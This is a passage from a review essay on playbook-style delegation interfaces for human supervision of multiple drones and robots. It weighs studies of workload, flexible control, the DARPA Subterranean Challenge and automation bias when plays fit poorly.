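| 48 checks | 96 s | 192 s |
| Total | 240 s | 246 s |

The play is now 6 seconds slower. It stops saving time once each check takes about 1.9 seconds longer than under waypoint control. If a clearer display cut the difference to one second, the play would save 42 seconds. A long mission could also make the play faster again, since an operator using waypoints would have to redraw the routes whenever the search moved along the coast.

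Shively and Sadler's 2020 NASA slides, *M:N Operations NASA/Uber Collaboration*, similarly distinguish "service time" (the attention each vehicle needs) from "neglect time" (how long it can then be left alone). These are the two times that limited the number of robots in Goodrich and colleagues' example. The slides list playbooks among the things that affect service time. A play that is quick to call but must be checked every minute does little to lengthen neglect time.

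Time is only one measure of workload. A researcher who reports that plays reduce workload may mean that operators make fewer inputs, feel less burdened, or do better on their other tasks. These claims often appear together, but any of them can be true without the others. An operator spared forty clicks may feel just as busy if the clicks were easy and watching the images was the hard part. An operator who feels less burdened may have become less attentive and started missing trucks in the images.

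### The early NASA comparison

In a 2009 study of one person supervising several drones, Lisa Fern and Jay Shively compared a playbook with manual control and with automation that handled one drone at a time. *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control* (Fern, Draper and colleagues, 2018) cites this study, a 2010 study by Shaw and colleagues, and a 2011 study by Miller's group as evidence that playbooks improve performance and reduce workload.

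Shively and Sadler's slides chart a simulation with what looks like the same design, and it may well be the same experiment. It compared "tools", meaning the basic controls, with "scripts" and plays. The slides list the steps each method needed to attack a target:

- With tools, the operator armed the laser, pointed it at the target, sent the coordinates to an armed drone, switched to that drone, armed the missile and fired.
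- With scripts, the operator selected a "Lase" script, switched drones, armed the weapons and fired.
- With plays, the operator selected "Prosecute Target" and fired.

The number of steps fell from six to four and then to two. According to the charts, participants using plays also reacted faster on the main task, hit more targets on a secondary task, and rated their workload lower on the NASA-TLX.

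This appears to support all three claims, and it is the only comparison described here in which people using plays reported a lower workload. But the slides don't give the number of participants or any statistical tests, so it is hard to know how reliable the result is. The step counts are more certain, although they come from the design of the interface and would be the same for any user.

The same slides describe a demonstration at Fort Ord, California, in April 2009, in which the operator used plays to direct a real uncrewed helicopter, a real ground rover and two simulated drones. They list "reduced operator workload" among its features. However, the demonstration was meant to prove that the concept worked in flight and included no comparison, so it cannot show that plays reduced workload.

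### Six pairs of operators sharing drones

In a much more detailed study published in 2018, Fern, Draper and colleagues from NASA, the US Air Force Research Laboratory and Israel gave pairs of operators a pool of drones to share. They used pairs partly because, in earlier studies, people controlling several drones alone had trouble following three or more sources of information and left some of their drones underused. They also cite Hancock and colleagues, who argued in 2007 that the effort of switching between video feeds becomes the bottleneck as automation and interfaces improve. If so, plays will help less than the saving in waypoints suggests, because the operator still has as many video feeds to watch.

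Twelve men aged 19 to 25 took part, in six pairs of friends or co-workers. All played video games for at least ten hours a week, and none had flown drones or served in the military. In each eight-minute run, one partner watched a building entrance in a city centre and the other watched a suburban road. Each pair shared either three or five simulated drones, and partners could ask each other for control of one.

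Each operator had four jobs, in order of priority. The first was to attack any military truck on which a gun suddenly appeared, after confirming it with a second drone's camera. The others were to track military trucks, mark civilian vehicles as friendly, and answer text messages about the mission.

Each pair of operators worked in three modes. In manual mode, they placed waypoints and aimed the cameras themselves. The "tools" mode, unlike the one in the slides, added three aids: lines showing where each camera pointed, automatic zoom to keep the same patch of ground in view, and a way to link cameras to look at the same spot. The playbook mode instead offered three plays, one for watching a point, one for watching a road and one for setting up an attack.

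| | Manual | Tools | Playbook |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Composite score (1 = the maximum) | 0.616 | 0.475 | 0.662 |
| Accuracy in attacking armed trucks | 56% | 32% | 60% |
| Time to attack in the city | 64.5 s | 32.2 s | 33.1 s |
| Civilian vehicles correctly marked | 58% | 60% | 66% |
| Messages answered | 64% | 54% | 55% |
| Time to answer a message | 28.4 s | 32.1 s | 23.6 s |
| NASA-TLX | about 50 | about 50 | about 50 |

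The composite score gave points for each job according to its priority and deducted points for mistakes. Playbook and manual both scored significantly higher than tools. Playbook had the highest average, which the report's summary describes as "the highest composite score compared to Tools and Manual". But it led manual by only 4.6 percentage points, and the difference was not statistically significant, even on a fairly lenient test.

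Fern and colleagues point out that the composite does not include speed. In the city, the playbook and tools modes each roughly halved the time operators took to attack. Fern and colleagues attribute both improvements to a feature the two modes shared, which helped the operator quickly get a second drone's camera onto the truck among the tall buildings. A designer could provide that feature without a playbook. On the open road, where the truck was easier to find, attack times did not differ significantly between the modes.

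The best evidence that plays helped with other tasks comes from the marking of civilian vehicles. Operators using plays marked about two more vehicles in every thirty than they did in manual mode, a significant difference. Fern and colleagues treat marking as a secondary task and take the improvement as a possible sign of spare attention. But the plays for watching a point and a road kept the cameras on the places where civilian vehicles appeared, which may be a simpler explanation. A task that didn't involve the cameras would be a better test of spare attention.

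In the text-message task, operators answered faster with playbook than in either of the other modes, but they answered slightly fewer messages than in manual mode, a difference of less than one per run. Fern and colleagues suggest that both aids may have narrowed the operators' attention to the camera pictures, while manual mode made them look around the whole screen. They add that the effect might fade with practice.

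Operators' workload ratings on the NASA-TLX did not differ significantly between modes, between areas, or between three drones and five. The averages had standard errors of about 2 points on the 100-point scale, so a drop of ten points would probably have shown up, but a drop of three or four could easily have gone unnoticed.

Composite scores were better with five drones than with three (0.617 against 0.552), but the gain did not differ significantly between modes, so there is no clear evidence that plays help more as the number of drones grows. The experiment was a weak test of this because two people shared the drones, an average of only 1.5 or 2.5 each. In the invented example, a play saved work overall only with more than three drones. Sharing drones also meant that partners' results were not independent, so the study had at most six teams to generalise from.

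Participants' opinions of the aids were a poor guide to their effect. On average they rated both the tools and the plays 6.75 out of 7 for usefulness, although their composite scores were 14 points lower with the tools than with neither aid. Inexperience may explain some of this, since people learned each mode from a briefing and two practice runs. The three plays also matched the mission closely, and Fern and colleagues warn that a small set of plays would be less certain to help where tasks change often.

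### One waypoint for a team of robots

In a pilot study at the US Military Academy at West Point, commanding robots as a group also reduced the number of inputs without a clear effect on perceived workload. Aldridge, Errico and colleagues, in *Integrating Human-Robot Teaming Dynamics into Mission Planning Tools for Transparent Tactics* (2025), had 22 soldiers, cadets and civilians move four simulated robots across a field in a wedge formation, stopping at three lines on the map. In one condition, participants placed a waypoint for each robot at each line, twelve in all. In the other, they placed one waypoint per line, and the robots kept the formation themselves. These group waypoints are not plays, but they save inputs in the same way.

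The group order cut the waypoints from twelve to three but did not make the mission faster. The mission took an average of 4.3 minutes with the group order and 4.0 with individual waypoints, and the average NASA-TLX scores were 12.5 and 14.2. Neither difference was significant. Both workload scores were low enough to leave little room for improvement, apparently because marching in a straight line across flat ground was easy with either method.

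Participants had significantly better situation awareness with the group order than with individual waypoints. Every 30 seconds the researchers asked them a yes-or-no question, such as whether the robots could crash into each other, and they answered 93% correctly with the group order and 88% with individual waypoints. Every participant scored 12 out of 12 for formation with the group order, against an average of 9.45 with individual waypoints. But the software kept the formation under the group order, so the perfect scores show only that the software worked.

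Aldridge and colleagues calculated that they needed 36 participants but used fewer because the study was a pilot. The two conditions also used different map programs, and participants with the group order placed all their waypoints before the robots set off, whereas the others had to stop and plan at each line. This difference in timing and the smaller number of waypoints could explain the better awareness equally well. If operators can give broad orders before things get busy, that would also be a practical advantage.

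Neither this study nor the one with six pairs rules out a modest reduction in felt workload. A 2017 review by Hocraffer and Nam, summarised by Ernst and colleagues, covered 27 papers on interfaces for managing drone swarms and concluded that more automation seemed to help with workload and situation awareness. That finding concerns automation in general, and even a swarm that needed no orders would support it, so it does not show whether designers should provide automation as plays. The RoboFlag experiments also measured workload, but mainly to compare flexible interfaces with restricted ones.

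### IMPACT and the defence of a base

The pairs in the 2018 study shared at most five drones, and each West Point participant had four robots. The Air Force Research Laboratory and its partners built IMPACT, the base-defence control station, to let one operator control many more vehicles. In *Enabling human-autonomy teaming with multi-unmanned vehicle control interfaces*, Calhoun, Bartik, Ruff and colleagues (2021) describe how the operator can choose different levels of control, from manual to fully autonomous, for different vehicles and tasks.

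The vehicles patrol the base until the operator has to respond to something, such as a report of an unidentified boat offshore or a standing order to check the ammunition store every half hour. The operator then calls a play and gives a location. One program recommends a vehicle based on travel time, fuel and weather, and another works out the quickest route that avoids no-fly zones. A third monitors the play's progress and warns the operator if, for example, the vehicle is going to be late.

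The laboratory first tried the system on seven volunteers, some drone pilots and the rest security troops who had defended bases abroad. Six of the seven completed a 20-minute mission with six vehicles. The trial had no comparison system, and its main purpose was to find faults in the design.

The second evaluation is more informative. Eight people with military experience, most of them former or serving drone pilots, each directed twelve vehicles: four in the air, four on the ground and four on the water. They trained for a full day and did four one-hour missions on another day. They did one simpler and one more complex mission with IMPACT, and one of each with a baseline system that represented the best existing control stations and had no plays.

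Operators did better with IMPACT than with the baseline on several measures of mission performance. They also needed significantly fewer mouse clicks to send vehicles on their tasks, found IMPACT more usable and preferred it. Draper and colleagues conclude that IMPACT supports effective management of a dozen simulated vehicles.

This is good evidence that IMPACT reduces inputs and reasonable evidence that the whole system helps people get more done, but it is weaker evidence about plays in particular. IMPACT also recommended vehicles, planned routes, kept a list of outstanding tasks and answered spoken questions, such as which vehicle could reach the flight line soonest. Any of these could account for part of the improvement. A fairer test would give the baseline operators the same route planner and task list, but not the plays. With eight participants, the size of any advantage would still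 be uncertain. The laboratory was also testing its own design.

Better performance and fewer clicks do not show that operators feel a lower workload, and an operator who can give orders quickly may give more of them. In an evaluation of IMPACT, operators called 388 plays in sixteen hours of missions, so each operator called a play about every two and a half minutes. Each call took several steps, from reading a message to confirming the plan, and each play added another job to keep track of.

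Each IMPACT operator controlled twelve vehicles and could see the camera pictures, but did not have to interpret them. A member of the research team, acting as a sensor operator in another room, did that and reported by text message or radio. In the study with six pairs, finding and identifying vehicles in the pictures was most of the job. IMPACT's operators therefore had an easier monitoring task than the number of vehicles suggests, and a real base would need at least one more person, or reliable recognition software, to interpret the pictures.

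Following the plays took effort even without the pictures. When Frost and colleagues tested IMPACT's task display with 24 participants, most agreed that it made clear which steps to take, with an average rating of 4.4 out of 5. But to check a task's progress, participants had to click on it and open a separate window. They asked for this information on the main display, and for an easier way to see which plays belonged to which task. An extra click or two at every check is the kind of extra work that cancelled the saving in the invented example.

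Frost and colleagues responded by adding a bar under each task's icon, with one segment that fills in as each step is finished. They also gave each task a colour, which is shared by all the plays called in response to it. An operator can then see at a glance that, for example, two of the three steps in dealing with a boat are done. Frost and colleagues expected the new display to make operators more effective and planned to test it against the old one. That test would directly measure how much the effort of monitoring a play depends on the display.

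## Whether operators do better when they can mix plays with direct control

The workload studies mostly compare plays with one other method of control, but a delegation interface is supposed to offer several methods at once. A computer game provides much of the evidence on whether having several methods is worth the time operators spend choosing and switching between them.

### Capture the flag with simulated robots

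In RoboFlag, two teams of simulated robots play capture the flag. A participant directs one team and tries to take the opponent's flag and bring it home. The participant can send robots to points on the field or give them plays, such as "patrol border". The opponent may attack or defend, so a good order can stop being useful mid-game. That makes RoboFlag a reasonable test of flexibility, although it leaves out much of a drone operator's job, such as interpreting camera pictures.

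In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) report three experiments with this game. Participants used a simple form of Playbook to direct up to eight robots against an equal number of opposing robots.

In the first experiment, where participants could not predict whether the opponent would attack or defend, the delegation interface raised the proportion of successful missions and shortened the time they took. This is encouraging because a fixed plan is least useful against an unpredictable opponent.

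In the second experiment, participants performed best when they could use both plays and waypoints, but they also rated their workload slightly higher. A player with both methods can, for example, leave three robots patrolling the border and steer the fourth around a defender. Having to decide when to do this may account for the extra workload. Most operators would probably accept a small increase in workload for better results, at least if they had attention to spare.

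### Four robots, then eight

*Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface* (Furukawa, 2005) describes the third experiment, which varied the granularity of the orders. Participants used eight interfaces, with either four or eight robots on each side. A superplay set a group of robots to attack, defend or do some of each.

| Orders available | One robot at a time | All robots at once | As many robots as the operator selects |
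| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waypoints only | Restricted | Restricted | Flexible |
| Plays only | Restricted | Not tested | Flexible |
| Superplays only | Not tested | Restricted | Flexible |
| Waypoints, plays and superplays | Not tested | Not tested | Flexible |

Participants did better with the flexible interfaces than with the restricted ones when they had four robots, but not when they had eight. Furukawa explains that performance drops more with restricted interfaces when the automation does a poor job or something unexpected happens. For example, a robot told to circle may keep circling when a person would drive it straight through a gap to the flag, and a participant who can only call plays can do little to correct it.

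That is awkward for delegation interfaces, whose main purpose is to let one person control more vehicles. The researchers suggest that managing the flexibility became too much work. In the most flexible interface, the participant had to pick a kind of order and the robots to receive it, then give the order. Four robots can form 15 groups, counting single robots, and eight can form 255. Dividing up eight robots sensibly is harder than dividing up four, even though nobody considers every possible group during a game.

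The workload ratings fit this explanation, since participants found eight robots significantly more demanding than four. They also reported higher workload with the three waypoint-only interfaces than with the interfaces that had plays. Along with the NASA slides, this is some of the better evidence that plays make the job feel easier.

Furukawa, who had helped run the experiment, tested the explanation with a computer model of the operator. The model divides the work into recognising the situation, deciding what to do and giving the order. Each small task varies randomly in length and makes demands on sight, hearing, thought, hand movement and speech. The model adds up these demands over 60 seconds.

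Two assumptions distinguish the interfaces: operators take longer to decide when they have more options, and they have to step in and correct the robots more often when the orders are less automated. Where the operator could select the robots, Furukawa set the chance of having to step in with four robots at 20% for waypoints, 10% for plays and 5% for superplays, and doubled these chances for eight robots.

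In 1,000 simulated runs for each interface and team size, workload followed a pattern that resembled the participants' ratings. The most flexible interface produced a high workload, particularly with eight robots.

The explanation could be right, but the model adds little independent support. Furukawa assumed how likely operators were to step in instead of measuring it, and the assumptions already made eight robots and more options harder to handle. The first version also estimated much lower workloads than participants had reported for the two interfaces that commanded all the robots at once. The match improved after Furukawa raised the chance of stepping in for those interfaces and reran the model. The model also estimates only workload, so it cannot show that extra workload cancelled the advantage in performance.

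With eight robots a side, a player can lose one without much harm, so precise control of each robot may matter less, and a crude order to the whole team may work well enough. That would also remove the advantage of flexibility, even if players weren't overloaded.

The label "flexible" also covers interfaces that don't mix plays with direct control. Three of the four flexible interfaces offered one kind of order and let participants choose only how many robots it covered. Only the last one let them combine plays with waypoints. The second experiment is therefore more direct evidence on mixing, and the third is mainly a warning about offering every choice at once. Designers can reduce the number of choices without removing any method, as IMPACT does with its ring of icons.

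### The cost of changing orders

Switching between kinds of orders may account for some of the work of managing a flexible interface. People respond more slowly just after changing tasks than when they repeat the same one, apparently because they have to put aside one set of rules and recall another. Psychologists call this delay a switch cost. It may partly explain why people worked more slowly with mismatched levels of automation in the Air Force experiments.

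To switch from attack to defence, a RoboFlag player using waypoints keeps clicking on the field, just in a different part of it. A player using plays has to drop one preset plan and think through another, and a player with both methods may also have to switch between them.

Calling a play also requires decisions. In the playbook style, as Goodrich and colleagues describe it, the operator has to choose both a play and the robots to carry it out. A better menu could shorten that step, but psychological switch costs would remain even with a perfect menu.

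A player using plays may also be slower to notice that the strategy needs to change. Similarly, people who guided a robot through a maze by waypoints were slower to notice that it had stopped. An alarm removed that delay, so a better alert might also help players.

Waypoints can be slow for a different reason. Each one redirects a single robot unless the interface lets the player select a group. An experiment could separate these delays by recording when the player first reacts and gives the first new order, and when the last robot receives its new instructions.

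A delay of a few seconds can decide a game of capture the flag, but it matters less in slower missions. IMPACT's operators called a play about every two and a half minutes, so five extra seconds per call would take up about 3% of their time. The delay could still matter if another aircraft were about to cross a drone's path.

### Steering an automatic planner

The RoboFlag studies examined the effect of letting people who use plays also give finer orders. Researchers at MIT started with nearly full autonomy and asked whether people could improve on it by guiding the planner.

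The simulator had four vehicles: a fixed-wing drone, a rotary-wing drone, an uncrewed boat and an armed drone. They had to find and track moving targets and destroy the hostile ones. The vehicles divided the tasks by auction, each bidding according to how much a task would improve its own plan. If searching a bay would add five points to the boat's plan and eight to a drone's, the drone would get the job. The operator decided which tasks mattered but did not assign vehicles to them or draw routes.

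When the planner found a better schedule, a button turned green. The operator could then compare the new schedule with the current one, accept it or try to change it. To request another task, the operator dragged it into a triangle on the screen, and the planner tried to fit it into the schedule. If the task did not fit, it popped back out. The operator could also mark areas to search.

*The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (Cummings, How and colleagues, 2011) compared people who guided this planner with one operator who always agreed with it and never added a search area. Each participant did three ten-minute missions, in which the planner offered a new schedule every 30, 45 or 120 seconds.

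People who guided the planner found more targets at every interval, by more than 20% and as much as 50%. They also searched up to 30% more ground at the two shorter intervals, but not at 120 seconds. They were no better at tracking targets or destroying hostile ones. The planner was already good at tracking, which requires rapid calculation, and destroying targets followed fixed rules once the operator approved.

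This suggests a sensible division of work, but these results come from only nine of the experiment's 31 participants. The other 22 ignored some or all of the planner's prompts and did significantly worse. The nine kept working with the planner but changed about 30% of its schedules. The 50% figure therefore shows what the most cooperative operators achieved and is little guide to how the average operator would do. Cummings and colleagues warn that, in their earlier research, operators who refused to work with the automation could make the whole system perform worse and increase their own workload.

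The planner also had a weakness that people could easily correct. To save computing time, each vehicle planned its search only four waypoints ahead, so it tended to search nearby. An operator could see a large unsearched area on the far side of the map and send a vehicle there. A planner with a longer horizon might leave less room for operators to improve on it.

A second MIT study, *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (Clare, Cummings and colleagues, 2012), let some operators change the planner's priorities. It used much the same simulator, with three groups of ten operators. The planner scored each schedule on ground covered, search tasks completed, targets tracked, hostile targets destroyed and fuel saved. One group could not change how much each measure counted, another could make one measure the top priority, and the third could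 give any combination of measures equal priority.

Everyone completed two 20-minute missions, one of which had instructions that changed every five minutes. The three groups did not differ significantly in ground covered, targets found, targets tracked or hostile targets destroyed.

The operators who could combine priorities had better awareness of the situation by some measures. For example, they were significantly better than the group with fixed priorities at correcting a target's label after a message revealed whether it was hostile. They also rated their own performance and confidence higher than the other groups did. The groups did not differ significantly in how long operators were busy or how they rated their workload, so being able to combine priorities seems to have added little work.

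The group with a single priority had more trouble. Its operators changed the priority an average of 28.3 times per mission, or about every 42 seconds, while the group that could combine priorities made 12.4 changes. Three operators in the single-priority group also destroyed a hostile target when the instructions forbade it, which nobody in the other groups did. This could be a coincidence, because all three would fall into the same group about 9% of the time even if the interface had no effect on violations. However, when the instructions were to find new targets as quickly as possible, the single-priority group found the most in the first five minutes.

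The study suggests that controls can create extra work when they don't match what the operator wants to do. An operator who wants the vehicles to both track targets and save fuel, but can select only one at a time, has to keep switching between them. One participant who could combine priorities still complained about the planner: "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things."

People may also like having control more than they benefit from it. Clare and colleagues describe an earlier study by Forest and colleagues in which six people planned drone missions with different interfaces. The best plans, judged by mission time and the value of the targets, came from an interface that did not let people change the planner's priorities. Participants still preferred the interface that gave them the most control. They may have had good reasons, because they said they had also considered risk, which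 the two measures left out.

### Manual control in the underground competition

DARPA's Subterranean Challenge tested groups of robots outside the laboratory. Each competing team sent its robots into unfamiliar tunnels, caves and underground buildings to find objects such as backpacks, phones and mannequins representing survivors. A team scored a point for each object it correctly identified and located to within five metres. Only one person on each team, the supervisor, could communicate with the robots once they were inside. According to *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022), this rule was meant to push teams to make their robots more autonomous.

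Team MARBLE, led from the University of Colorado Boulder, at first designed its robots to work with very little human help. Ohradzansky, Rush and colleagues (2021) report in *Multi-Agent Autonomy* that the team changed its approach because of field trials, adding a joystick and a way for the supervisor to set goal points on the map. The team wanted to avoid manual control in normal operation, but sometimes nothing else could free a robot and get it exploring again. Goal points were also useful when the supervisor spotted somewhere worth a closer look.

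MARBLE came third in the 2021 final, with 18 of the 40 objects. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) reports that, after launching four robots, the supervisor took over five times during the hour-long run, always by driving a robot directly, for about 18 minutes in total. Two of these interventions, one through a narrow cave passage and one through fog, opened up areas that yielded eight of the 18 points. In the fog, the robot's planner could not find a way forward, but the supervisor could see enough through the camera to drive. Once the robot was through, the supervisor let it explore by itself again.

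That is close to the ideal use of a flexible interface, because the supervisor dealt with the one part of the job that the software could not do and then handed control back. But the two successful interventions took about 14 minutes, during which the supervisor had less attention for the other robots. The supervisor spent another 200 seconds trying and failing to drive a robot down some stairs over an unreliable radio link. By the end of the hour, the supervisor had also missed three objects in the information the robots sent back, which the team attributes to a high workload. Nobody can say how many points a hands-off supervisor would have scored, but eight of the 18 points is a large share to make up by checking reports more carefully.

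Manual control was also a safeguard against faulty software. *CERBERUS* (2022) describes an earlier round in which a bug repeatedly triggered the return-home command on one of the team's robots, even after the supervisor had told the robot to keep exploring. After 54 minutes the supervisor turned off autonomous exploration and continued with waypoints alone.

Team CoSTAR, led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, kept manual navigation commands alongside Copilot, an automated assistant that planned and tracked the tasks for setting up and launching the robots. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues, 2022) reports that the first version of Copilot left the supervisor with less to remember but required more interaction, because the supervisor still had to start many tasks and confirm that they were finished. The team then automated more steps.

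In an earlier round without Copilot, launching each robot took more than five and a half minutes on average. In one run at the final, the team launched six robots in five minutes and 31 seconds. The team had also redesigned the whole interface by then, so the improvement was not all due to Copilot. The supervisor could still send any robot to a chosen point by clicking on the map.

Engineers wrote these accounts about their own systems, and none compares the results with those of robots operating without human intervention. Still, three teams with different software all found uses for manual control in a competition designed to discourage it. Their experience supports keeping some direct control available, even in a system that rarely needs it.

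### From short games to trained crews

Most people in the laboratory experiments had only just learned to use the system. Participants in the first MIT study had about half an hour of training before their three ten-minute missions. A trained crew might use a flexible interface better, because they would know which plays work and could choose between methods without much thought. Practice usually reduces the delay and errors caused by switching, though it rarely eliminates them.

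Military experience could also make people less willing to work with the automation. None of the nine cooperative operators in the first MIT study had military experience, and participants with such experience tended to view uncrewed vehicles negatively. But the German fighter pilots who tested team orders for drones reported very high trust in them.

The best evidence on experienced operators comes from a team that tied for the highest score in the underground final and came second on the tie-break. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, first reviewed records of four one-hour runs in natural caves. The operators had driven robots by hand less than 4% of the time, which suggested that the robots might manage without them.

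The researchers then tested this with real robots on an outdoor course in Brisbane. Two expert operators, each with about 100 earlier runs, completed twelve half-hour missions between them. In six missions, the operator could direct the robots freely. In the other six, the robots explored by themselves and the operator only checked their reports of objects.

| | Operator could direct the robots | Robots explored alone |
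| --- | --- | --- |
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Average time to first detection | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Average time from detection to operator's review | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Average time from review to scoring | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |

With an operator directing them, the robots found nine more objects and covered about 11% more ground. In routine conditions, they did about equally well with or without this direction. The operator helped most when something went wrong, such as a narrow gap blocking the robots from part of the course, or when one area looked more promising than another.

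The operators rarely drove the robots manually. For 70% of mission time they used "directed autonomy", assigning a task or marking a priority area and leaving the robots to work out the rest. The useful middle ground for these experts was therefore an order less detailed than a waypoint, much like the MIT operators' search areas.

Operators rated mental demand, time pressure and effort significantly higher when they directed the robots than when they only checked reports, and they took longer to deal with each report. The higher workload is consistent with the second RoboFlag experiment and suggests that flexibility still adds workload after training.

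The experiment has some weaknesses. The missions in which the operator could direct the robots always came first, so the operator had already seen the course by the second mission, which may explain some of the faster checking. In the autonomous missions, operators also could not correct a robot's mistake about what an object was or where it lay, which may account for some of the nine missing objects. Two operators, both from the team that developed the system, cannot represent trained crews in general.

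People with long practice and real robots also benefited from being able to step in, so the advantage seen in the laboratory probably carries over to trained crews, though it may be smaller. A gain of about 10% over good autonomous software seems more realistic than the 50% from the MIT simulator, and it will vary with how often the software gets stuck.

This evidence compares a mixture of control methods with full autonomy. It does not show whether trained crews would do better with plays and waypoints together than with either alone, the comparison the RoboFlag studies made. To find out, researchers would need to have experienced operators use all three arrangements on the same long missions, after enough practice that they no longer have to think about the menus. They would also need to vary the number of vehicles, because the RoboFlag result that matters most for putting one person in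 charge of a large fleet is that the advantage disappeared with eight robots.

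## What happens when no play fits or a play goes wrong

Direct control helps only operators who realise in time that they need it. In the underground competition, supervisors often had an obvious sign of trouble, such as a robot stuck in fog. A drone carrying out the wrong play may give no such sign, because it still flies smoothly.

### Four kinds of trouble

Suppose the operator with four drones is still watching the building and the road. The operator may call the wrong play, or the right one with the wrong details. Conditions may change while a play is running, or the operator may need something done that no play covers.

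| Trouble | Example | Who can notice, and from what | What the operator can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong play | The operator means "watch road" but selects "search area" | The operator, from routes of the wrong shape | Cancel it before launch, or replace it afterwards |
| Right play, wrong details | The operator marks the wrong road | The operator, from the place on the map; the software, if the plan is impossible or unusual | Edit the detail and let the software replan |
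| Changed world | A removal van blocks the north door | The operator, from the camera picture; the software, if it measures whatever changed | Edit the play, or steer the drone to a better view |
| No suitable play | The truck turns onto a farm track | Mainly the operator, who cannot find an order that fits | Adapt the nearest play, or take direct control |

If an operator calls a search instead of a road patrol, the planner's feasibility check will not catch the mistake, because the drones are able to search an area. The operator's best chance of noticing it is to look at the proposed routes before confirming them. A search route is easy to tell from a road patrol because it goes back and forth across a field. Other mix-ups are harder to see. "Watch road" and "follow vehicle" would send a drone along the same route while the vehicle stayed on the road, so the mistake might show only when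 the vehicle turned off.

Wrong details can be just as hard to spot. In 1995 an airline crew flying into Cali, Colombia, entered part of a beacon's name into the flight computer and took the first match on the list, which was a beacon near Bogotá. The computer turned the aircraft towards it as instructed, and shortly afterwards the aircraft hit a mountain. The same mistake can happen whenever a playbook suggests a value for a blank, and a misheard spoken order can also fill a blank wrongly. It would help if the confirmation screen showed an order's consequences as well as its contents, for example "this road is 14 km from the building".

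The software can detect a change in the world only if it measures the right thing. If it cannot recognise a blocked view, the operator has to notice the removal van in the picture. An operator who looks at each of the four pictures in turn for 15 seconds will get back to the north door within 45 seconds, but one who is busy chasing a truck may not look at it for ten minutes.

The lack of a suitable play is the hardest problem for software to detect, because every play in the library may be working correctly. Repeated correction is one possible clue. An operator who has edited "watch road" three times in five minutes is probably using it for a job its designers did not intend. The software could point this out and offer waypoints instead, though this would give the operator one more message to read.

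In all four cases the operator needs time to think, but the drones keep moving. At 20 metres per second, a drone covers 1.2 kilometres in a minute. A "hold" button that makes the drone circle in place would give the operator some of that time, provided the screen also shows how long the fuel will last and whether anything else is using that airspace. Designers also have to decide what "cancel" does. If cancelling a play sends the drones home, an operator who cancels "watch building" to fix a small mistake will leave both doors uncovered.

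### Experiments on plays that do not fit

Miller's group calls the most awkward of these situations "non-optimal play environments", in which either no play exists for the behaviour the operator needs or the existing plays fit it badly. A bad fit may be more dangerous than having no play. When no play exists, the operator knows that another method is necessary. When a play does half the job, the operator may be tempted to use it, and its icon doesn't show that it fits badly.

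The group took up the subject, with Army sponsorship, because plays had already shown benefits in the situations they were designed for. By 2011 it had run three experiments on poorly fitting plays. It had four worries:

- Complacency: operators check less because the play usually works.
- Expectation: they see what the play ought to produce and overlook what it is producing.
- Loss of training: they get out of practice at doing the job without plays.
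- Automation bias: they accept the software's choices unchecked.

In 2010, Shaw, Miller and colleagues reported an experiment on the benefits and drawbacks of delegation. Participants supervised three simulated drones. The experimenters varied how abstract the available orders were (three levels) and the workload (two levels). They also included one unexpected event that participants could handle only by manual control.

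Participants responded fastest when they had both the highest-level plays and manual control, the opposite of what we would expect if plays made people slow to step in. A likely reason is that plays can control two drones while the operator steers the third. Participants may also have noticed the event sooner because they had less to do. Either explanation supports giving operators plays and manual control together, but not an interface that offers plays alone.

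Experimenters have good reason to give each person only one surprise, because people who have had one start watching for the next. But a single response time depends heavily on where the person happened to be looking. Suppose people glance at the relevant part of the screen every 20 seconds. They will then notice an event anywhere from 0 to 20 seconds after it happens, purely by chance. Between two groups of twelve such people, a difference in average response time of less than about five seconds could easily be chance.

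Single events are even less informative about rare failures. If one operator in ten would miss an event completely, there is still a 28% chance that nobody in a group of twelve would miss it. The result may also depend on the kind of event, since a surprise that plainly calls for manual control is easier to handle than a play that is doing the wrong thing without obvious signs.

Two of the group's four worries also take time to develop. People who learned the plays that morning have had little time to become complacent, and none to forget how they did the job before. I think the 2010 result is good evidence that plays need not slow recovery, but weak evidence about crews who have used them for a year.

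### Reasons to expect slower recovery

People with an automated aid can miss things they would have caught without one. *Automation*, a study of decision aids, compared people's performance on the same events with and without an aid. It found that failures to respond came from having the aid rather than from a general tendency towards complacency. People with the aid did modestly better on all the other events. A playbook could easily have the same mixed effect, improving results in routine operation but leading people to miss more problems when something goes wrong.

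Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, describe an experiment in which some of the mistakes were lethal, at least on screen. Twelve students and military personnel each supervised four drones, which had to destroy air-defence targets at set times. There were four versions of the display, with three people using each:

- a table of times and upcoming actions;
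- a coloured timeline with the same information;
- the timeline with warnings of busy periods and suggestions for avoiding them;
- the timeline with software that armed and fired the weapons by itself, giving the operator up to 30 seconds to veto each action.

The last version is management by exception. Sometimes a text message removed a target from the list, and the operator had to make sure no drone fired on it. This was the third kind of trouble, because the plan could still run after the reason for it was gone.

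Operators destroyed eight targets by mistake, seven of them in the busier of their two missions. Each operator had nominally three chances to make this mistake in the busier mission and two in the quieter one, which gives error rates of about 19% and 4%. The difference was statistically significant.

People with the automatic weapons had more time to look around and seemed to understand the current situation best when asked about it. They still destroyed more wrong targets than people with either of the other two timelines. Cummings and Mitchell suggest that they were content to let the computer fire without checking its actions against the updated list, which would be automation bias.

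The evidence for that reading is thin. The number of mistakes did not differ significantly between the four versions, as one would expect with eight mistakes and three people per version. People with the plain table had no automatic firing to rely on, yet they made more mistakes than people with the two middle versions. Perhaps the table was harder to read. Cummings and Mitchell nevertheless advise caution about management by exception where a mistake could release a weapon, and think that higher automation may suit reconnaissance. Their advice seems right even without support from their experiment, because a missed veto does much more harm when the drone is armed.

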